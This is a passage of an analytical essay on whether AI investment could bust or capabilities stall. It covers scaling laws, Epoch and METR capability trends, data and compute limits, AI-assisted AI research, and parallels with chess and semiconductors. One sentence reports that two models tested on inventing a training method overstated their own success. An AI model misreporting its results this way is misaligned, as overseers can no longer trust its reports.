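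Performance on specific tasks often doesn't follow a simple trend as models scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Changes to the experimental setup that looked harmless could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists several ways in which tasks depart from a simple trend. On some tasks, models fail until they reach a certain size and then improve suddenly. On others, larger models do worse, or do worse at first and better later. A finer measure of success, such as partial credit, removes some of the sudden jumps, but not all.

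Forecasts have improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of many openly available models. The network predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, without assuming any particular shape for the curve. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percent, against 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models absent from its training data. An average error of 2 percent would be good enough for many business plans, but an average can hide a few large misses. Because the method extends a model's past accuracy, it probably helps least with tasks that no model can do yet, and much of the hoped-for revenue depends on those tasks.

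More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even when researchers could not have predicted those capabilities. If this holds widely, a developer who lowers the loss can be fairly confident of getting a more capable model, without knowing which new tasks it will be able to do. That is a much better position than Lenat's with Cyc, but the developer still can't predict sales from the loss.

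### Average scores and the Epoch index

Averages over many tasks move more smoothly than results on any one task, because sudden jumps and failures partly cancel out. The best-known average is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and includes only models with at least four scores. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The index avoids this problem by combining easier and harder tests on one scale.

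Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since September 2024 it has risen by 14 points a year. The faster rise came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A straight line fits each period well, so on a chart the index can look as predictable as loss.

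The top score has been harder to predict than it looks. Extending the line for ordinary models would have given about 144 for June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. Even the newer line has been too low recently. It predicted 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval of about 164.5 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the trend.

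Both surprises were good news for AI companies, so they are hardly evidence of a coming stall. But a forecast that was off by 18 points was not reliable, and the biggest error came from a change in post-training, which scaling laws for pretraining loss do not cover. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration may not be general. Developers reward reasoning models for answers that a computer can check, and checking is easy in mathematics and programming but much harder in most other work.

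### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in units that are easier to picture. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their coauthors introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

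Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A METR researcher explained that a horizon of 27 hours refers to the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50 percent chance of success, not to how long the model can work unsupervised. Models usually finish much faster than people (METR, 2026). The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20.

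The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

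Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Part of the early growth in horizons may therefore have been easier than it looked. The recent growth is more impressive because it came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

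How far the trend applies outside METR's tests is in dispute. METR's latest update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's employees considered none of the evaluations that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the time horizons implied by benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam finds that the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. He converts scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, which adds error, and some tasks at a real company may be impossible for anyone. However, such errors would have to be very large to explain even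 the smaller gap.

### Trends over time are not scaling laws

Epoch AI and METR both plot their results against a model's release date rather than its training compute. This matters for the argument about busts because a trend by release date combines the effects of higher spending, better algorithms and new training methods, which developers have pursued all at once. A scaling law, by contrast, lets a developer estimate what ten times the compute would do to the loss if everything else about the training stayed the same.

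A calendar trend can therefore speed up or slow down while the scaling law stays the same. AI itself is one possible cause of a speed-up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

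If investors pulled out, developers would run fewer experiments and train smaller models, and the trends would probably flatten. Arguing that funding will continue because the trends are steady is therefore circular, since the trends partly depend on funding. Scaling laws do not have this problem, but they predict only a model's loss.

### What better models are worth to workers

The most direct evidence on economic value comes from experiments that give workers different models. The first was *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 models or with no AI. A tenfold increase in training compute made translators 12.3 percent faster, raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, and increased their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

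Merali's study is the closest anyone has come to a scaling law for economic gains. A 16 percent gain from ten times the compute can be worthwhile because a developer pays for training once and can sell the result to millions of people. Some of that gain may not have come from compute, since models with more compute tend to be newer and to benefit from better methods. Merali estimated that continued scaling could raise American productivity by at least 6.9 percent over ten years, but this assumes that the translation results carry over to a large part of the economy, and translation is unusually well suited to language models.

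A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), extended the approach to consultants, data analysts and managers. In one analysis limited to people who used AI and received a grade above zero, the estimated effect of training compute on earnings per minute was positive, but its standard error was almost as large, so the result is compatible with a large benefit from scale or with none. The study's tables separate "agentic" tasks, in which the AI carries out a series of steps with tools, from simpler ones, which is sensible because the newest products are mostly agents.

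More recently, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the models only four months apart, and they are 7.5 points apart on Epoch's index. The effect is far bigger than the one Merali found, but METR calls the experiment a pilot, and one would expect current models to do best on a single task with a measurable goal.

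In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. A tool can be valuable without replacing an employee, but a customer who reads about a record score and expects to replace staff could easily be disappointed, as many buyers of expert systems were.

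### Chess during the AI winter

Predictable progress in computer chess did not prevent AI's bust in the 1980s. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and a faster computer can look further. Around 1980, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his chess machine, Belle, against each other at different search depths. Each additional level of depth added roughly 200 rating points, enough for the deeper version to score about three-quarters of the points.

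This was a kind of early scaling law. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion applied to chess too, so a faster computer could search only a few steps further ahead, but those steps made it play much better. Belle reached master level in 1983. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought, which beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while attendance at AI conferences was still falling.

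Computers kept getting better at chess throughout the bust, but this did not stop it. None of the companies that failed had depended on how well computers played chess for their revenue. The comparison with today is somewhat unfair, because people pay for many of the things language models do. But it does show that predictable improvement protects a field from a bust only if funders care about what is improving.

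### Chips before and after 2001

The semiconductor case is harder to dismiss because chips were useful, general-purpose and in demand almost everywhere. For decades, manufacturers planned around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The trend held through the crash of 2001, when leading companies moved on schedule to a new generation of chips with smaller features.

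Worldwide chip sales fell 32 percent, from $204.4 billion in 2000 to $138.9 billion in 2001. They fell because customers, including makers of communications equipment with unsold stock, stopped ordering, not because the technology had disappointed anyone.

The industry also underestimated the fall in sales while it was happening. In mid-2001, its statistics body, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, expected sales to fall 13.5 percent that year, to $176.8 billion (Computerworld, 2001). By October, it expected a fall of 32 percent (The Register, 2001). The forecasters had some of the best data in any industry and a technical trend more reliable than any in AI.

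Spending on factories fell even more than sales. Chipmakers' purchases of manufacturing equipment dropped 41 percent, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). That is close to the roughly 50 percent drop that would count as an investment bust. Recovery was slow at first, and chip sales reached only $140.7 billion in 2002, according to Vision Systems Design's *Global chip sales up 1.3% in recovery year* (2003).

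By 2007 sales had reached $255.6 billion, a quarter above their old peak, but they fell again in 2008. Space Daily's *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001* (2009) puts the full-year decline at just 2.8 percent, but December sales were 22 percent lower than a year earlier. This time the cause was a global recession. Chips kept improving in line with Moore's law, but that did not prevent demand from falling.

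### Whether investors can plan on scaling

Defenders of the present boom can reasonably reply that investors in expert systems had no way to estimate what another million dollars of rules would achieve, while a developer today can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it and cancel the project if the gain looks too small for the cost. This makes a sudden technical disappointment less likely, which played a large part in the fate of machine translation and of British AI research. The chip industry's history supports the reply over the long run. Manufacturers kept developing new generations of chips through the crash, partly because they could be confident that the next one would work, and sales eventually passed their old peak.

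Predictable scaling would rule out an investment bust only if the loss curve holds at sizes nobody has tested and developers have enough data and chips to stay on it. The lower loss must also produce abilities that customers want, on tasks where forecasts are still unreliable, and customers must pay enough to cover the cost of the build-out.

The developer also has to keep the return on its investment, and a public scaling law may make that harder because every competitor can fit the same curve and decide to build at the same time. If they all do, the market may have more computing capacity than customers need, and prices will fall even though each company's technical forecast was correct. A company with a secret advantage might avoid this, but outside investors would then find it harder to check its forecast.

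Timing is a separate problem, especially for companies that borrow. A chipmaker that borrowed in 2000 expecting demand to keep growing was right in the long run, since the industry sold more chips in 2007 than ever before. But in 2002 sales were still 31 percent below their peak, and loans due that year had to be repaid from those lower sales.

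## Whether scaling could stall on data or computing power

A developer can use a scaling law to predict what a larger training run would achieve, but still has to find the text, chips and electricity for it. If one of these ran short, scaling would stop even though the law was still correct. That would cause a capability stall, meaning little gain on useful work for about two years, only if developers had no good substitute for the scarce input and recent gains had come mainly from larger runs.

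### Running out of human text

The argument that a shortage of data will end progress runs as follows:

1. Larger training runs need more text.
2. People have written a limited amount of text worth training on, and the total grows slowly.
3. No other kind of data works as well.
4. Therefore models will stop improving at a useful rate once developers have used it up.

The need for text grows more slowly than the need for compute. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, text grows in proportion to model size. Compute grows with the product of the two, so a developer using four times the compute needs only twice the text.

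Researchers estimate the supply of text by multiplying the number of web pages that search engines index by the average amount of text on a page. They then subtract text too poor to help a model, and raise the total because a model can learn from the same text more than once. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the supply at the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

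These dates assume that training runs keep growing quickly, and some leading models took less computing power to train than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. (Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 calculations uses about 18 trillion tokens. If compute then grew fourfold a year, the text required would double each year and reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030. A company that trains small models on extra text, to make them cheap to run, would reach that total sooner.

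Much of that text is also hard to collect, clean or license. In the December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that GPT-4-class models had already used most of the readily available data. Further growth would need new ideas, such as training on YouTube videos instead of their transcripts, and nobody outside the companies knew which ideas had been tried.

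### Substitutes for new text

The weakest premise is that nothing can replace new human text. The simplest substitute is to reuse old text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes through the same data worked almost as well as new data. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Repetition would therefore delay a shortage by a few years at most, and estimates of the text supply already allow for some repetition.

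Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training, has no such fixed limit. Critics cite "model collapse", which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found when they trained several generations of models on the output of earlier ones. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first, and then quality fell. But their experiments mostly replaced human text with synthetic text. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added synthetic data to the original data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, the collapse did not happen. Synthetic text still needs an outside source of quality, such as a filter, a stronger model or a test of whether the answer is right.

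Training on checkable tasks provides that test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This method requires problems and a checker, not more human writing. A comparison in Kaplan's article separates it from pretraining. The table gives the figures as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

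| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o at predicting text and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining also helped, but by less. A shortage of text would have prevented GPT-4.5's gain but still allowed most of o3's.

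This reply is weaker where answers are hard to check. Narayanan and colleagues doubted that extra reasoning would help much with tasks like translating into a language with little written text, because a model cannot work out by reasoning an idiom it has never seen. They also showed that when a model generates solutions until a slightly faulty checker accepts one, results can peak after about ten attempts and then get worse, because the checker accepts some wrong answers.

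Pretraining has not stalled either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of text, and only a few of the models came after the change. Still, if the field had exhausted its useful data, the decline in loss should have slowed.

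### Chips, memory and electricity

A similar argument about hardware is that training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but factories and power stations cannot grow that fast for long, so training runs and the models they produce will stop improving. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, tested this by estimating the largest training run that each limit would allow by the end of the decade. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations.

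| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images, audio and video | Equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
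| Latency, the delay as signals pass through a model and between chips | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 required, would probably be possible by 2030, and that electricity would run short first.

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 calculations on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the training run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 calculations would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler number formats to halve the energy per calculation, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as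 much power as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts. All the data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, had about 5 gigawatts of capacity at the time.

Companies with enough money can get around much of this. Epoch AI estimated that power infrastructure would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips it supplied, and that developers could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to. A power shortage is therefore more likely to delay a developer than to stop it, although a three-year delay would count as a stall if nothing else improved in the meantime.

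The main limits on chip supply in 2024 were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Memory also matters after training, because a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory of a group of connected chips whenever it answers a question. A company may therefore be able to train a model that is too large to offer to millions of users at a reasonable price.

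Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that local opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. The total probably overstates the lost capacity, since a developer turned away by one county can build in another. Utilities have also objected. Two of them tried to limit Amazon to 300 megawatts after it arranged to take up to 960 directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs.

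More recent work has not overturned the 2024 conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, again treats growth in compute as the main driver of progress and projects that this growth can continue to the end of the decade. But total compute capacity is growing more slowly than the fourfold rate, at 2.6-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page as of November 2026. If the largest training run grew fourfold every year while capacity grew 2.6-fold, the run's share of capacity would rise by about half each year. Starting from a tenth of the world's capacity, that share would reach 100% in a little over five years.

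Developers may not try to keep up that rate. From Llama 3.1 in July 2024, fourfold annual growth would have led to training runs of about 6 × 10^26 calculations by July 2026, and most of that year's Claude models used less than a sixth of that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov cautions that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest may have used more. Even so, the size of a single training run looks like a less pressing limit than it did in 2024. A shortage of compute would still affect training, running models for customers and testing research ideas.

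### Getting more from each calculation

Developers can improve models without more compute by using it more efficiently, such as through a new network design, cleaner data or a better training recipe. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year, meaning the same result would take about a sixth of the compute a year later.

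Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in capabilities in recent years. He is well placed to know, and the modest size of most Claude training runs supports his claim. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so whether better algorithms can make up for a shortage of compute depends on how much compute it takes to find them.

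Some algorithms improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still under a hundredfold after they added other improvements estimated from earlier research. Most of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with compute, above all the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If such changes are typical, algorithmic progress would slow once training runs stopped growing.

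Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the mechanism but thinks it distorts recent estimates only slightly. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test the new methods at the 2025 size, where they might match what the old ones would do with 2.5 × 10^25 calculations, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson expects the real correction to be small because companies probably compare methods every few months, before compute has grown much. It would be far larger over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Davidson doesn't know how the companies measure their progress, and he asks them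 to publish the data that would settle the matter.

Finding new algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. This would be true even if every improvement worked equally well at every scale.

### What slower growth in compute would do

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on this dispute. Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so the table compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale, with the 24-fold rate as 100 percent.

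| Yearly growth in training compute | Pace of progress if algorithmic gains continue unchanged | Pace if algorithmic gains slow in the same proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 100% | 100% |
| 2.6 times | 86% | 69% |
| 2 times | 78% | 50% |
| No growth | 56% | 0% |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's formal model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives results like those in the last column. They assume that spending on compute also pays for the experiments behind better algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that time horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. If compute grows at the slower rate OpenAI has projected, some milestones in the model arrive several years later than they would if the past trend continued.

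Progress at half the present pace would still not be a stall. METR's time horizon would double about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, and the Epoch index would rise about as fast as it did before reasoning models. Investors who had paid for faster progress might be badly disappointed, but customers would keep getting noticeably better products. Capabilities would come close to stalling only if growth in compute stopped almost completely and algorithmic progress depended on compute as heavily as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

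Their model leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do more and more of the research themselves. That could change the result, because algorithmic progress could then continue or even speed up while compute grows slowly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence for such a speed-up comes from the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according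 to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, for example, efficiency gains would have to come about 2.8 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, and Cotra estimates that this means four to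 nine times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks AI's help may now have to equal about a tenfold increase in labor. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12 times, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Tadepalli (2026) explains the same data with a smaller contribution from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples labor, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.1, but if the company also quadruples its compute for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of 4. Allowing for such purchases, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's confidence about training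 compute doesn't address this argument, which concerns compute for research. However, Tadepalli infers the extra purchases from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic has not published the figures that would confirm them.

The speed-up may also have started with an ordinary change in training method. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may have adopted the same kind of training later. This explanation fits METR's lower estimate for all companies together, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It is harder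 to reconcile with METR's view that AI is the main cause now, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that view.

Google DeepMind's account of how AI contributes to its progress changed within two months. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", the lab reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab credited one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. On November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if AI does much of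 the work without making the whole process faster, for example because people have to wait for experiments to finish. Kavukcuoglu was also promoting a new product line in a competitive market.

In a direct test, "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (Epoch AI, October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their success. This doesn't contradict METR, because an assistant that writes code, runs experiments and finds errors can save researchers a great deal of time without having original ideas.

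AI assistance has probably made a stall less likely over the next year or two. Progress has sped up at Anthropic, at least, and AI seems to be part of the reason. But AI assistance can't yet reliably substitute for compute. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the pace of progress through labor alone takes about 3.5 times the labor, and AI labor also requires chips.

### The "wall" of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had run into problems with their next models. Larger training runs had apparently brought smaller improvements than the companies expected. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Many people concluded that AI progress had stalled.

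Narayanan and colleagues answered a month later that it was too early to say so. They accepted that the companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but saw several possible reasons. The runs might have failed technically, perhaps because training across several data centers is difficult. The models might have been only slightly better than GPT-4, or the companies might still have been improving them. They also advised against trusting insiders' claims for or against scaling. Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money for it, and just as much reason to play it down once he was running a startup with much less money. Narayanan and colleagues expected rapid short-term gains from letting models reason for longer, but thought these gains would be uneven and harder to predict.

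The best models were already improving faster when the reports appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. The reports were partly right, since better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score by less than reasoning training raised o3's. But in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster.

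Narayanan and colleagues were right to reject the claim that AI had hit a wall, and their prediction that progress would be uneven still fits the gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on tasks that require judgment. But they were too cautious about reasoning, writing that it remained to be seen whether generating millions of tokens would help with any real problem. Within two years, agents were completing software tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

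This episode is limited evidence about later claims of a stall, because the industry had a replacement ready. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 two months before the reports appeared. If gains from reinforcement learning also shrink, developers may not have another method as far along. A new report of a wall would also be more credible if loss, test scores and results on real work all flattened together for longer than the usual gap between releases. Companies' unreleased models could show this before the public ones do, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they already affect estimates of the pace. Only Anthropic's internal models make it hard to believe that the company made a single jump in 2026 and otherwise kept to its old rate.

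## Whether general-purpose systems are safer than narrow ones

However fast developers improve their models, somebody has to pay for them. Many people think this is less of a problem than it was in the 1980s because a language model has so many uses. If law firms give up on it, hospitals may still buy it. How much protection this gives depends on what "general" means, and people use the word for three different things:

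- A multitask system does many different tasks.
- A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these conditions in 1995, and their examples included the steam engine and the electric motor.
- Application-independent progress means that developers can keep improving a technology whichever of its uses succeed or fail.

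A technology can be general in one of these senses without the others. The electric motor changed almost every industry, although it only turns a shaft. A Swiss Army knife does many tasks but hasn't changed any industry. Chess programs made application-independent progress in the 1980s, since they kept improving although no industry depended on them.

### How widely people use the models

Today's models can do many kinds of tasks. In its Economic Index for June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude into more than 30 categories by what they produced. The most common were explanations (17 percent of conversations), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent). People also asked for recipes, translations, database queries and fan fiction.

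ChatGPT's users are similarly varied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. These categories are broad, and practical guidance alone covers anything from exercise plans to homework.

Use is also becoming less concentrated in a few tasks. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai traffic fell from 24 percent to 19 percent in the three months to February 2026. Part of the change came from casual users, many of whom arrived after a Super Bowl advertisement. PPC Land reports that personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of traffic. Casual users make usage more varied but may bring in little revenue.

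The models probably count as a general-purpose technology too. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*). The models keep improving, and thousands of companies build their own products on them. It is harder to tell how many of those products are real inventions and how many are just rebranded chat interfaces.

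Investors can still lose money on a general-purpose technology. Semiconductors are a standard example, yet chip sales fell 32 percent in 2001. The benefits can also take decades to arrive. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost twenty years after the first public power stations opened. And much of the benefit goes to users. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO* that Anthropic points investors to the more than $40 trillion of value that knowledge workers generate each year, far more than the sellers of AI models could collect.

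### The diversification argument

The case for safety in many uses is the same as the case for owning many shares instead of one. Suppose a developer sells a model for ten uses that bring in equal revenue, and each use has a 30 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* uses fail is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* uses out of ten. Adding the results for six, seven, eight, nine and ten failures gives 0.047. The developer therefore has about a 5 percent chance of losing six or more uses, and only about six chances in a million of losing all ten. A company with a single use would have a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

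If there is also a 10 percent chance that a shared cause makes all ten uses fail together, the chance of losing six or more becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.047, or about 14 percent. The chance of losing all ten rises from six in a million to slightly over one in ten.

This comparison is a little unfair, because adding the shared cause also raises each use's chance of failure from 30 percent to 37. To keep it at 30 percent, the separate risk has to fall to about 22 percent. The chance of losing six or more uses is then 11 percent, still more than double the original figure. Finding more customers doesn't remove the shared risk. With a hundred uses, losing sixty or more to independent failures would be practically impossible, but the 10 percent risk from the shared cause would remain.

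The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The important question for AI is whether a shared cause is plausible, and there are several candidates.

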